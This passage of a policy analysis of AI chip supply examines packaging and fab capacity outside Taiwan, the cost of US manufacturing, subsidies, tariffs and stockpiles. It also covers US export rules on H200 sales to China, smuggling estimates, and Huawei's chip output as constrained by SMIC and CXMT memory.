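- **Logic outside Taiwan.** AI chips get 16,000 wafers a month in 2026, which is about what Apple would leave in a full Arizona fab. They get 40,000 in 2028 and 72,000 in 2030, from the newer fabs in Arizona, Texas and Japan.
- **Packaging outside Taiwan.** TSMC does about 90% of this work, all of it in Taiwan, and some of its competitors' lines are in Taiwan too. The estimate allows 4,000 wafers a month elsewhere in 2026, 20,000 in 2028 and 75,000 in 2030.
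- **Delay.** If plants are two years late, the capacity outside Taiwan in 2028 is what it was in 2026, and in 2030 it is what companies had planned for 2028.

| Year and schedule | Logic outside Taiwan | Packaging outside Taiwan | Share of AI-chip output that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 2028, plants on time | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028, two years late | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 2030, plants on time | 30% | 25% | 25% |
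| 2030, two years late | 17% | 7% | 7% |

At least a third of HBM supply would probably survive in every case, so packaging is always the bottleneck. With a two-year delay, a smaller share would survive in 2028 than in 2026, because planned output would have doubled while the plants outside Taiwan stayed the same.

The estimated 25% share for 2030 is optimistic because Amkor expects to finish its second phase only at the end of 2029, and a new packaging line takes time to reach full output. If the plants outside Taiwan could handle only half as many packaging wafers as assumed, the share would be about 12%.

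The outlook for 2030 is better in absolute terms than in percentages. At 14.4 chips per wafer, 75,000 packaging wafers a month would be enough for about 13 million B300-sized chips a year, more than the 11.7 million that the forecast HBM supply would allow worldwide in 2026. But by the shortfall formula, with the stock growing 2.3-fold a year, losing Taiwan for a year would still leave users' compute 42% below plan if a quarter of output survived, compared with 54% if 4% did.

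The overseas fabs also depend on Taiwan for engineering. TSMC develops its processes there and sends engineers abroad to solve problems. The Arizona fabs could probably keep running their existing processes without that help, but they would have trouble starting new ones.

### What do American wafers cost?

Estimates of the extra cost of making chips in the United States have fallen over time, though they measure different things. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, put it at about 50% in 2022. TechPowerUp reported in 2025 that operations in Arizona cost 30% more than those in Taiwan. The same year, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that chips from Arizona cost her company between 5% and 20% more, and TechInsights estimated that processing a wafer there cost less than 10% more.

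The low estimates are plausible once a fab is running well. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* includes the argument that people exaggerate the cost gap, because machines make up most of a fab's cost. An EUV machine costs about the same in Phoenix as in Tainan, and labour is only around 2% of a wafer's cost.

High cost estimates for Arizona usually include construction, which is slower and more expensive in the United States than in Taiwan, and the early period when a small fab spreads its fixed costs over few wafers. Arizona also has fewer local suppliers of chemicals and parts. TSMC hopes to reduce costs as the site grows, but it will be starting up new fabs there for years.

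TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four in the next few years, according to 张. Two points of its third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion is about $930 million. TSMC can afford this with a gross margin of 66%, but it probably would not have accepted the cost without pressure from customers and governments.

Users of AI compute would barely notice the premium. At $20,000 per wafer and 18 finished chips per wafer, the logic in a B300 costs about $1,100, so a 30% premium adds about $330. In the earlier example of a server that costs $75,000 per chip, this raises the cost of a rented hour from $3.21 to $3.22 if buyers pay only the extra cost, or to $3.28 if Nvidia keeps its percentage markup. Packaging costs about $1,000 per chip, so also paying a 30% premium on packaging would roughly double the increase in the hourly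 cost, to between 1% and 4%.

Akimitsu likewise argues that, for AI supply in general, inputs such as packaging are a small share of the final cost, so losing them is much more dangerous than paying more for them.

### Grants, tax credits, tariffs and shares

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the US government $39 billion for grants to chip factories. TSMC won a $6.6 billion grant and $5 billion in loan guarantees. The grant was about 10% of the $65 billion that TSMC then planned to spend on three fabs, but is only 2.5% of the $265 billion that the company now plans to spend in Arizona. It would also cover only about seven quarters of the margin that TSMC loses, at the current rate, because of its overseas fabs.

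Tax credits are probably worth more than the grants. The act let companies deduct 25% of the cost of a fab and its machines from their taxes, and Congress raised this to 35% in 2025. On a $20 billion fab, the credit could be worth $7 billion, more than TSMC's whole grant. Under the 2025 law, the credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, which may help explain why TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab that December.

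US efforts to build chip factories have had mixed results so far. Arizona had no leading-edge foundry production, but after about four years of construction it had a fab with yields matching Taiwan's. Samsung scaled back its plans in Texas, and the government cut the company's grant from $6.4 billion to $4.7 billion. Intel's Ohio site was delayed by at least five years despite one of the largest awards. None of these projects had produced a CoWoS line in the United States by the end of 2026. Government money seems to have worked best when a company already had customers for the new plant.

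In August 2025, the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion in grants it had promised but not yet paid. Intel got the money sooner and no longer had to meet the construction milestones attached to its grant. The government also received the right to buy more shares cheaply if Intel gave up majority control of its foundry business, which discourages a sale. The deal made Intel less likely to run out of money or leave the foundry business, but it did not bring Intel any orders for accelerators. Without the milestones, the government also has less power to make Intel build on time.

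In January 2026, the United States put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced AI chips, but exempted those for American data centres, start-ups and research. Without an exemption, the tariff would add $10,000 to the price of a $40,000 B300 and about 39 cents, or 12%, to the cost of renting one for an hour. This increase is several times the premium for making the chip's logic in Arizona. It would give Nvidia a strong reason to move production, but American users would pay the tariff for years before there was enough domestic packaging capacity to avoid it.

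The trade agreement that the United States and Taiwan announced the same month ties tariff relief to building fabs in the United States. Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion there, and Taiwan's government promised to guarantee another $250 billion in credit. A company that builds a U.S. fab can import 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity free of chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times once it is finished. For a fab with a planned capacity of 30,000 wafers a month, the allowance would fall from 75,000 to 45,000 when construction ends. This gives a company that wants to keep importing as much tariff-free a reason to start another fab. But the allowance is worth little while the largest American buyers are exempt from the tariffs anyway.

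TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plan in July 2026, six months after the agreement. It is hard to say how much the threat of tariffs contributed, because American customers were also asking for more wafers than TSMC could make. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) relayed a report that these customers had already booked all the output of four Arizona fabs.

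### Are subsidies worth it, and would a stockpile be cheaper?

Chang called the American effort an "expensive exercise in futility" in 2022. Critics argue that subsidies pay companies to duplicate plants that already work well in Taiwan, or to build what they would have built anyway. If several governments subsidize plants at once, they could create a glut. A plant also adds little security if it depends on Taiwan for the next production step, as Arizona's AI chips still did in 2026.

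The case for subsidies is that the premium is small compared with the possible loss. A 30% premium on logic and packaging for all 11.7 million B300s in the 2026 example would cost an extra $7.5 billion a year. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade would cost the world about $5.9 trillion. New plants that could prevent 5% of that loss would be worth the premium if the chance of a blockade were at least about 2.5% a year. Private companies have too little reason to pay the premium themselves, since most of the loss would fall on others.

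The complaint about duplication is also weak during a shortage, when every fab is full. But full fabs have no spare capacity for an emergency, and while EUV machines are scarce, a machine sent to Arizona may be one that Taiwan doesn't get. In that case, subsidies move production to a safer place without adding much to the total.

The strongest criticism of the spending is that, for AI compute, a subsidy for packaging should buy much more security per dollar than a subsidy for another fab, at least until the shares of logic and packaging outside Taiwan are about equal. The estimate for 2028 puts 25% of logic but only 10% of packaging outside Taiwan. Packaging would then limit output, so another fab would add nothing to the surviving share, while doubling the packaging would double it. Packaging plants are also cheaper. Both phases of Amkor's Arizona campus will cost about $12 billion in total.

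Stockpiling's clear advantage over both is that it could help in 2027. But new AI chips are poorly suited to storage because they lose value quickly. A reserve of three months' output in the 2026 example would hold 2.9 million B300s worth about $117 billion. At 7% interest, and with the price of equivalent computing power falling by 30% a year, the reserve would cost about $43 billion a year, nearly six times the premium for American logic and packaging. Part of the $117 billion is Nvidia's profit, so the cost to society would be lower, but still very large.

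A reserve would also take chips away from users who need them now. Even if its managers continuously replaced old chips with new ones, every chip would reach a data centre three months late. With the stock growing 2.3-fold a year, users would have 19% less compute than otherwise for as long as the reserve was maintained. A three-month halt in shipments, which the reserve is meant to guard against, would cause the same shortfall only temporarily.

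Stockpiling chips makes more sense during a glut. If a government bought unsold chips after a fall in AI spending, it would pay less and leave few other users short, and its orders might keep some new plants from being cancelled. Retired H100s would be even cheaper because their owners have already recovered most of the cost. However, someone would have to keep power and buildings available for them.

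Materials and parts that are cheap and age slowly are the easiest to store. TSMC's helium inventory helped it through the loss of Qatari supply, and packaging companies could also hold spare substrates, glass cloth and machine parts. Once Arizona has packaging lines, TSMC could keep a few months' worth of unpackaged logic dies there. At about $1,100 of logic per B300, three months' worth would cost roughly $3 billion, compared with $117 billion for finished chips. The dies would be useful only if the lines could package them quickly, which is another reason to build more packaging capacity than normal demand requires.

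## How much compute does China gain or lose through US chip export rules?

Export rules can change who gets AI compute even if no factory opens or closes. Under the main assumptions of IFP's model, unrestricted sales of a cut-down Blackwell chip would have given China about 13 times as much new compute in 2026 as no sales. The US government instead allowed sales of an older chip, the H200. China seems to have received only a small part of what the US approved, mostly because its own government held back purchases.

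### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

In October 2022, the United States began to require licences for selling its most powerful AI chips to China, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designed slower versions for China, the A800 and H800, but a revision in October 2023 restricted those too. The revised rule uses total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit width of each operation. A chip needs a licence if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) is 5.92 or higher. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,400, and its large die kept its density below the limit. Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence until April 2025, when the government began to require one.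 A few months later, the government agreed to grant some licences.

President Trump refused to allow the B30A, the cut-down Blackwell, in November 2025 but allowed the H200 a month later. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department judges applications for H200s and similar chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), the exporter has to show that the sale won't reduce the production capacity available to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory has tested the product. The chips also had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Blackwell chips stayed banned. Washington issued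 further rules on 16 November 2026, and the next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

### The Institute for Progress model

IFP's October 2025 report estimates how much new AI compute the United States and China would each obtain in 2026, depending on what Washington allowed. It was written when the B30A was still under discussion. That chip would have had half the logic and memory of a B300 at about half the price, and IFP calculated that a training cluster built from B30As would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s. The model has three inputs:

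- *P*, the production of American designers, is 6.89 million B300-equivalents.
- *C*, the production of Chinese designers, is 0.167 million.
- *s* is the share of American production that goes to China, legally or otherwise.

Of the American chips that don't go to China, the United States gets 75% and its partners get 25%. If supply is inelastic, every chip sold to China is one fewer for everybody else, and the ratio of American to Chinese compute is

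US advantage = 0.75*P*(1 − *s*) / (*C* + *sP*).

If supply is elastic, manufacturers make additional chips for China and American buyers lose nothing:

US advantage = 0.75*P* / (*C* + *sP*).

In the elastic case, *s* is measured against the production companies had planned before China's orders arrived. These two formulas reproduce all nine of IFP's scenarios.

| Scenario | *s* | China's new compute, million B300-equivalents | US advantage, elastic supply | US advantage, inelastic supply |
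|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 0% | 0.17 | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, some smuggling | 4% | 0.44 | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| "Conservative" exports | 16% | 1.30 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| "Baseline" exports | 28% | 2.12 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| "Aggressive" exports | 45% | 3.27 | 1.6 | 0.9 (China leads 1.1 to 1) |

In the conservative case, China buys 26% of Nvidia's output, which was its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, and nothing from other American designers. IFP estimates Nvidia's share of the industry at 63%, based on its share of TSMC's advanced packaging, so 26% of Nvidia's output is 16% of the total. The baseline case raises China's share of Nvidia's output to 45%. IFP modelled this on 2024, when Chinese companies stockpiled chipmaking machines and several suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue in China. In the aggressive case, China buys 45% of the whole American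 industry's output, including chips that Google and Amazon normally keep for their own data centres.

In the aggressive case with elastic supply, IFP's text mistakenly describes China as buying 31% of planned production. That share would give an American advantage of 2.2, but the printed result of 1.6 requires 45%. The 31% is almost certainly China's share of sales after production has expanded to serve it, since 0.45/1.45 = 0.31. The error doesn't change the conclusion.

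In 2026, the supply of new chips with HBM was probably closer to inelastic than elastic, because memory and packaging were both short. Two B30As would have used about as much of each as one B300. In the baseline case, American buyers would then have received about 1.5 million fewer B300-equivalents, or 28% less. That is a serious loss, but the American advantage falls from 31 times China's compute to 1.7 times mainly because China's compute grows almost 13-fold.

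In this model, the rules therefore deny China between 1.1 and 3.1 million B300-equivalents a year, compared with the 0.167 million it makes itself. The estimate assumes Chinese companies would be free to buy.

### Why 31 to 1 is fragile

With no exports and no smuggling, the American advantage is 0.75*P*/*C*. Because *C* is very small, an extra 100,000 B300-equivalents for China would cut the advantage from 31 to 19, while taking 100,000 away from the United States would lower it only from 30.9 to 30.3.

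IFP's value for *C* is also very uncertain. It averages two analysts' estimates of Huawei's 2026 output, 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents, and multiplies the result by 1.5 to include other Chinese designers. Using only the low estimate would give an advantage of 56 to 1, and using only the high one would give 22 to 1. This uncertainty has little effect once exports are large. In the baseline case with elastic supply, doubling *C* lowers the advantage from 2.4 to 2.3.

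Epoch AI's later estimates are higher for both countries, at 23 million H100e for Nvidia in 2026 and 0.88 million for Huawei. Dividing Nvidia's output by 63% gives 36.5 million H100e for all American designers, of which the United States gets 27.4 million. Multiplying Huawei's output by 1.5 gives 1.32 million for China. The American advantage is then about 21 to 1, or about 15 to 1 if IFP's American figure is kept. The estimate for Huawei roughly doubled between the two sources, while the one for Nvidia rose by about 40%. Both multipliers date from 2025, and the 1.5 used to account for other Chinese designers is a particularly rough guess.

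The choice of number format has an effect of similar size. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (December 2025) puts the American advantage with no exports at 21 to 1 if Blackwell chips run 8-bit arithmetic and 49 to 1 if they run 4-bit arithmetic. The October report used the bit-width method, which rates a B300 1.5 times as high. Dividing its 31 by 1.5 gives 21, so the 21 to 1 figure seems to reflect a different way of counting the same chips. IFP thinks most AI training did not yet benefit from 4-bit arithmetic in late 2025. If that changes, the American advantage will grow even if no one buys more chips, because neither the H200 nor Huawei's chips of that time could run 4-bit arithmetic.

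These ratios all cover one year's new chips, not the installed stock. IFP put the American lead in operating supercomputers at about five to one in 2025.

### Licences for 880,000 chips

The H200 is older than the B30A would have been but still attractive in China. According to IFP, it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth. A training cluster of H200s would cost around 50% more than a B300 cluster with the same 8-bit performance. IFP estimated that unlimited H200 exports would reduce the American advantage in new compute to between 1.3 and 4.0 times, or to between 2.1 and 6.7 times if American companies made full use of 4-bit arithmetic.

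American companies applied for licences to sell 3,444,160 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 of them in 21 applications, according to a department summary dated 11 May and reported in J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). In one application, Nvidia asked to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent. The department approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu.

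The total of "more than 879,000" approved chips includes AMD's MI325X as well as Nvidia's H200. The primary source, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), gives only this total. Press reports put the number of H200s at 579,868. *Trump administration cleared 580,000 Nvidia AI chips for China* (Mark, 2026), a blog post, gives the split, with 300,000 chips for AMD. The two parts add up exactly to the department's total, which makes the split credible, though a blog is a weak source for it.

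Few of these chips shipped in the first half of the year, and the licensing records list the approvals as "Approved, not shipped". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, Nvidia forecast third-quarter sales of $108 billion, assuming no revenue from data-centre chips in China.

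That turned out to be slightly too low. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the H200's generation) to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). This is about 2% of the revenue Nvidia had forecast, compared with 26% in IFP's conservative scenario. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, and prices between $24,000 and $40,000 would give a range of 60,000 to 100,000.

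On the same November earnings call, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments and expected none in the next quarter. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

The table below puts these quantities into IFP's formula for elastic supply, using Epoch AI's production figures. It treats every chip as one H100e, which slightly understates the compute of AMD's chips, and it excludes smuggling.

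| H200-class chips reaching China | Where the number comes from | US advantage in new compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | No exports | 21 |
| 80,000 | Nvidia's third-quarter sales | 20 |
| 879,868 | Chips that Washington approved by May | 12 |
| 3,444,160 | Chips that companies applied to sell | 6 |

Approving every application could therefore have mattered a great deal. The approvals Washington gave could have mattered too, since they covered 880,000 H100e, as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in the whole year. But the sales that followed barely changed the ratio.

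They were also small compared with the compute China already had. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100e, so 80,000 H200s would add about 3%. ChinaTalk claims confidence in that total only to within a factor of ten. Its estimates from chip supply and from the needs of Chinese AI models agree almost exactly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the second estimate depends on an assumed rate of use. As Nick Corvino's companion article describes, it starts from a minimum of 558,000 H100e and reaches 2.8 million by assuming that the whole fleet does useful work only 20% of the time. At 40%, it would be 1.4 million.

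### Beijing's limit was lower than Washington's

For most of 2026, the Chinese government restricted H200 imports more tightly than the US government did. In July, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of the chips to train models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference. These details come from AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report, which adds that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November.

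Beijing says it wants to rely less on American technology, which may or may not speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. In October 2025, IFP predicted that Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips would probably be short-lived or become narrower, because Huawei couldn't meet demand. Chinese companies clearly did want more chips than they got, but IFP's prediction about Beijing has so far been wrong. IFP also suggested that Beijing might be refusing weaker chips such as the H20 to get better ones. That is less plausible now that Beijing has spent months limiting imports of a chip almost six times as powerful, although it may still have been holding out for Blackwells.

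Legal imports can't exceed the smallest of what Washington licenses, what Beijing admits and what the seller ships. In 2026 Washington licensed about 880,000 H200s, Beijing's limit was perhaps 200,000, and Nvidia shipped perhaps 80,000. While Beijing's limit is lower than Washington's, a looser US policy adds nothing to China's compute, and a stricter one removes only chips that Beijing would have admitted. If Beijing would have admitted 200,000 H200s in total, China lost at most about 120,000 through Nvidia's halt in November, or 9% of what Chinese designers were expected to make that year.

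But Beijing could quickly change its mind. About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Moving them all to the mainland would add almost half as much compute as China's own designers were expected to produce in 2026. That might no longer be legal, depending on why Nvidia stopped.

This stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $18 billion, but Nvidia reported sales of $2.4 billion. The stockpile also slightly exceeds the 579,868 H200s that Washington had reportedly approved by May. Nvidia or its distributors may still have owned most of the chips, and Washington may have granted more licences after May. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, so it had enough to send. The Reuters figure may also be too high.

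If the figure is right, the chips in Hong Kong sat unused during a severe shortage. 600,000 of them would earn about $12 billion a year at $2.35 an hour, the March rate for one-year H100 rentals. The January rule was meant to prevent exports from hurting American customers, but its condition concerns production capacity, so existing chips can meet it even when American start-ups can't find H200s.

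Chinese companies have also turned to weaker chips. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. That is nearly 15 times Nvidia's H200 sales in the third quarter. The card complies with the export rules. If this means it needs no licence, its TPP is below 4,800, or about 30% of an H100's. Three million cards would then provide at most 0.9 million H100e, which would still match Huawei's expected output for 2026.

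These are orders, and in 2025 Beijing told companies to stop buying a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D. Such cards are also a poor substitute for H200s in training. But IFP's model leaves them out, because it estimates American production from TSMC's packaging capacity, and RTX cards generally use neither CoWoS nor HBM. Nvidia could sell China a lot of compute in these cards without making fewer B300s, which is the situation the elastic formula describes.

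### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

The most widely used estimate of smuggling is from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, which put it at 140,000 AI chips in 2024, the middle of a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. IFP assumed that all 140,000 were H100s, equivalent to 37,000 B300s, or 4% of American production that year. It then applied the same 4% to 2026 and got 276,000 B300-equivalents, more than its estimate for all Chinese designers combined.

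Smuggling may not grow in step with production, though. Smugglers need willing buyers in other countries, false paperwork and ways across the border, and doubling Nvidia's output doesn't double any of these. If they moved the same amount of compute in 2026 as in 2024, the American advantage with no legal exports would be 25 to 1 in IFP's model, rather than 11.7 to 1. If they moved the same number of chips and all of them were B300s, it would be 17 to 1. Assuming that smugglers move a constant share of production is the most pessimistic of the three options for the United States, and IFP offers no evidence for it beyond the 2024 estimate.

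Prices in China show that smugglers were not bringing in enough chips to meet demand, but they don't show how many arrived. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $920,000) for a server with eight H200s, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. That was about three times the price a year earlier, though IFP gives $400,000–500,000 for such a server in 2025. Servers with Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company can legally import, cost over 20 million yuan. A price can triple because supply shrinks or because demand grows, and Chinese demand for AI was growing quickly.

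Licensing can also make smuggling easier. The House committee said that Nvidia's applications named several firms the committee considers possible fronts for chip smuggling. Nvidia replied that its approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. A licence for H200s doesn't remove the reason to smuggle Blackwells, so IFP's December model assumes that some smuggling continues. Legis1 reports that guidance the Commerce Department issued on 31 May appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes, and that lawmakers from both parties objected at the July hearing. If companies can keep such chips, the smugglers bear most of the risk.

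### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% chance that the number would be between 150,000 and 600,000. He counted only chips that Chinese companies would own, not those they would rent abroad.

| Source of compute | Grunewald's forecast, B300-equivalents | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports of H200s | About 192,000 (60%) | About 21,000, if Nvidia sold 80,000 chips |
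| Huawei chips made in China | About 80,000 (25%) | About 232,000, from Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei |
| Smuggled chips, and Huawei chips made abroad through intermediaries | About 48,000 (15%) | Unknown |

If the last row is right, the later figures add up to about 300,000, very close to his central estimate. But the mix is almost the reverse of what he expected. Legal imports were about a ninth of his forecast, and Huawei's output may be nearly three times his forecast. The Huawei figure is an estimate and may include some of the chips in the last row. Chips from other Chinese designers would add to the total, as would the RTX cards if Beijing let them in, but the total will probably still fall within his range.

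Grunewald's figure for smuggling is also much lower, at about a sixth of the 276,000 that IFP assumed, even including the Huawei chips made abroad. Nothing published since then settles which figure is more accurate.

The forecast of total compute could therefore be accurate even though its largest component was badly wrong. That may be good enough for a planner who only needs to know how much compute China will have. But someone using the forecast to judge the value of American licences would have expected about nine times as much compute from them as China seems to have received.

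## How much AI compute can China make for itself?

Huawei designs the chips that China hopes will replace imports, but it depends on other companies to make them. SMIC makes the logic dies for the newest designs, and the memory increasingly has to come from CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), China's largest memory maker. In 2026 Huawei could still use a stockpile of foreign memory, so its output that year was higher than China could have managed alone.

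### Processor dies without EUV

SMIC makes the Ascend 950, Huawei's main new design of 2026, on its N+3 process, which uses multipatterning instead of EUV. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC's wafers take about eight months to become packaged Ascends, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

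A slow production line can finish as many wafers a month as a fast one, but any expansion takes longer to increase output. A wafer that SMIC started in May 2026 won't become working chips until about January 2027. Yield also improves more slowly, because engineers wait months to learn whether a change helped.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ a lot. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) forecasts 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and finer by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of 100,000 within two years, a fivefold increase, and 500,000 by 2030. The fivefold increase implies a starting point of only about 20,000. The higher targets look doubtful, since SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said in November 2026 that some equipment orders were taking more than 24 months to arrive (Pan and Baptista,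 *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*, 2026).

Export controls have kept EUV machines out of China but leave many other tools available. In 2025 ASML could still sell China the NXT:1980, a DUV machine that Patel and colleagues consider good enough for 7 nm chips. They also point out that Japan and the Netherlands often match new American controls about six months late or not at all, which gives Chinese companies time to stock up. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024 and is building its own fabs.

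### Why memory has been the tighter limit

The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, according to Patel and colleagues, who put the total from all suppliers at 13 million. An Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, uses eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips.

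Once that stockpile was gone, they expected Huawei to depend on CXMT, which would make about 2 million stacks in 2026. They estimated that this was enough for 250,000–300,000 chips. The middle of that range corresponds to 2.2 million stacks:

2,200,000 stacks / 8 stacks per chip = 275,000 chips

Those chips need 550,000 logic dies. If only 14% of dies work, as in the earlier example of a large die on an immature process, SMIC would need about 50,000 wafers, less than one month of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected it to have in 2026. Any further dies would sit in storage for lack of HBM. With enough HBM, Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs that year. They also noted that Beijing had asked Washington to relax its HBM controls in trade talks, but had not asked for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

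Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's capacity is a more immediate constraint than Chinese companies' ability to design chips. This is compatible with a memory shortage, because a designer that has secured some HBM, or uses another kind of memory, still has to compete for SMIC's wafers. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) describes China's access to advanced logic, HBM and advanced packaging as severely constrained.

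CXMT already makes ordinary memory in large volumes, but HBM also requires etching thousands of vertical holes through each die, filling them with metal, thinning the dies and stacking them. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. By August 2026, CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in the B300, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). In October, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that CXMT planned to start production even though as little as 20% of its chips were usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the usable share at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. SK Hynix would therefore get 2.3 to 3.5 times as many usable chips from the same number produced.

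Controls on HBM tools have gaps too. Patel and colleagues say that the most advanced stacking machines are restricted but that CXMT can run older ones more slowly at little extra cost. CXMT could still buy leading equipment from Japan for the vertical holes. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu are also building stacking lines, so restricting only CXMT would leave other Chinese companies free to stack HBM.

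### Epoch AI's model of Huawei

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Epoch AI reached this estimate by adding up the chips that each source of memory could support. The table's last column divides its total of 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) among the chips, counting each Ascend 950 as half an H100.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
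|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, and savings from HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with Chinese memory provide about 500,000 H100e of this total, or 2% of the compute Nvidia is expected to produce. The total is just under 4% of Nvidia's expected production.

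Half of the units use no HBM. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, and has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. Huawei intends the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer, which needs high memory bandwidth.

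The stockpile estimate follows from Epoch AI's assumptions. If Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, at 16 GB each, it started with 166 million GB. Its production in late 2024 and 2025 used about 122 million GB, including memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 44 million GB or so is enough for 280,000 910Cs at 160 GB each, including waste. Smuggled memory used in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

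Other inputs are weaker. The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is a reported production target. The smuggling estimate is based on unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors, and Epoch AI calls it highly speculative. The model's total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of what Huawei expected to ship, but that shows only that the total is consistent with Huawei's plans.

For later years, Epoch AI asks what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many memory wafers CXMT will devote to HBM each month: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 a year later, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers grow. It also assumes XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of which goes to Huawei. For comparison, it assumes Nvidia gets 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and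 44% in both 2027 and 2028.

Because production is growing so fast, delays greatly reduce the number of chips finished in 2026. CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of the year, and Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend. Only wafers started by the end of July can become chips in 2026. If CXMT's rate rises steadily from 5,000 to 30,000 over the year, it starts about 86,000 wafers in those seven months. The last five months of 2025 add at most 25,000, for a total of no more than about 111,000. A full year at 30,000 a month would produce 360,000. Epoch AI says its two timing adjustments reduce the 2026 estimate by a factor of four.

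Epoch AI projects that, using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce about 0.5% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1% in 2028, when Huawei's output would reach just under 1 million H100e. Epoch AI assumes that memory remains the limit. If SMIC's wafers or China's packaging capacity ran short first, Huawei would make fewer of these chips. But the projection leaves out chips like the 950PR, so Huawei's total output could be higher.

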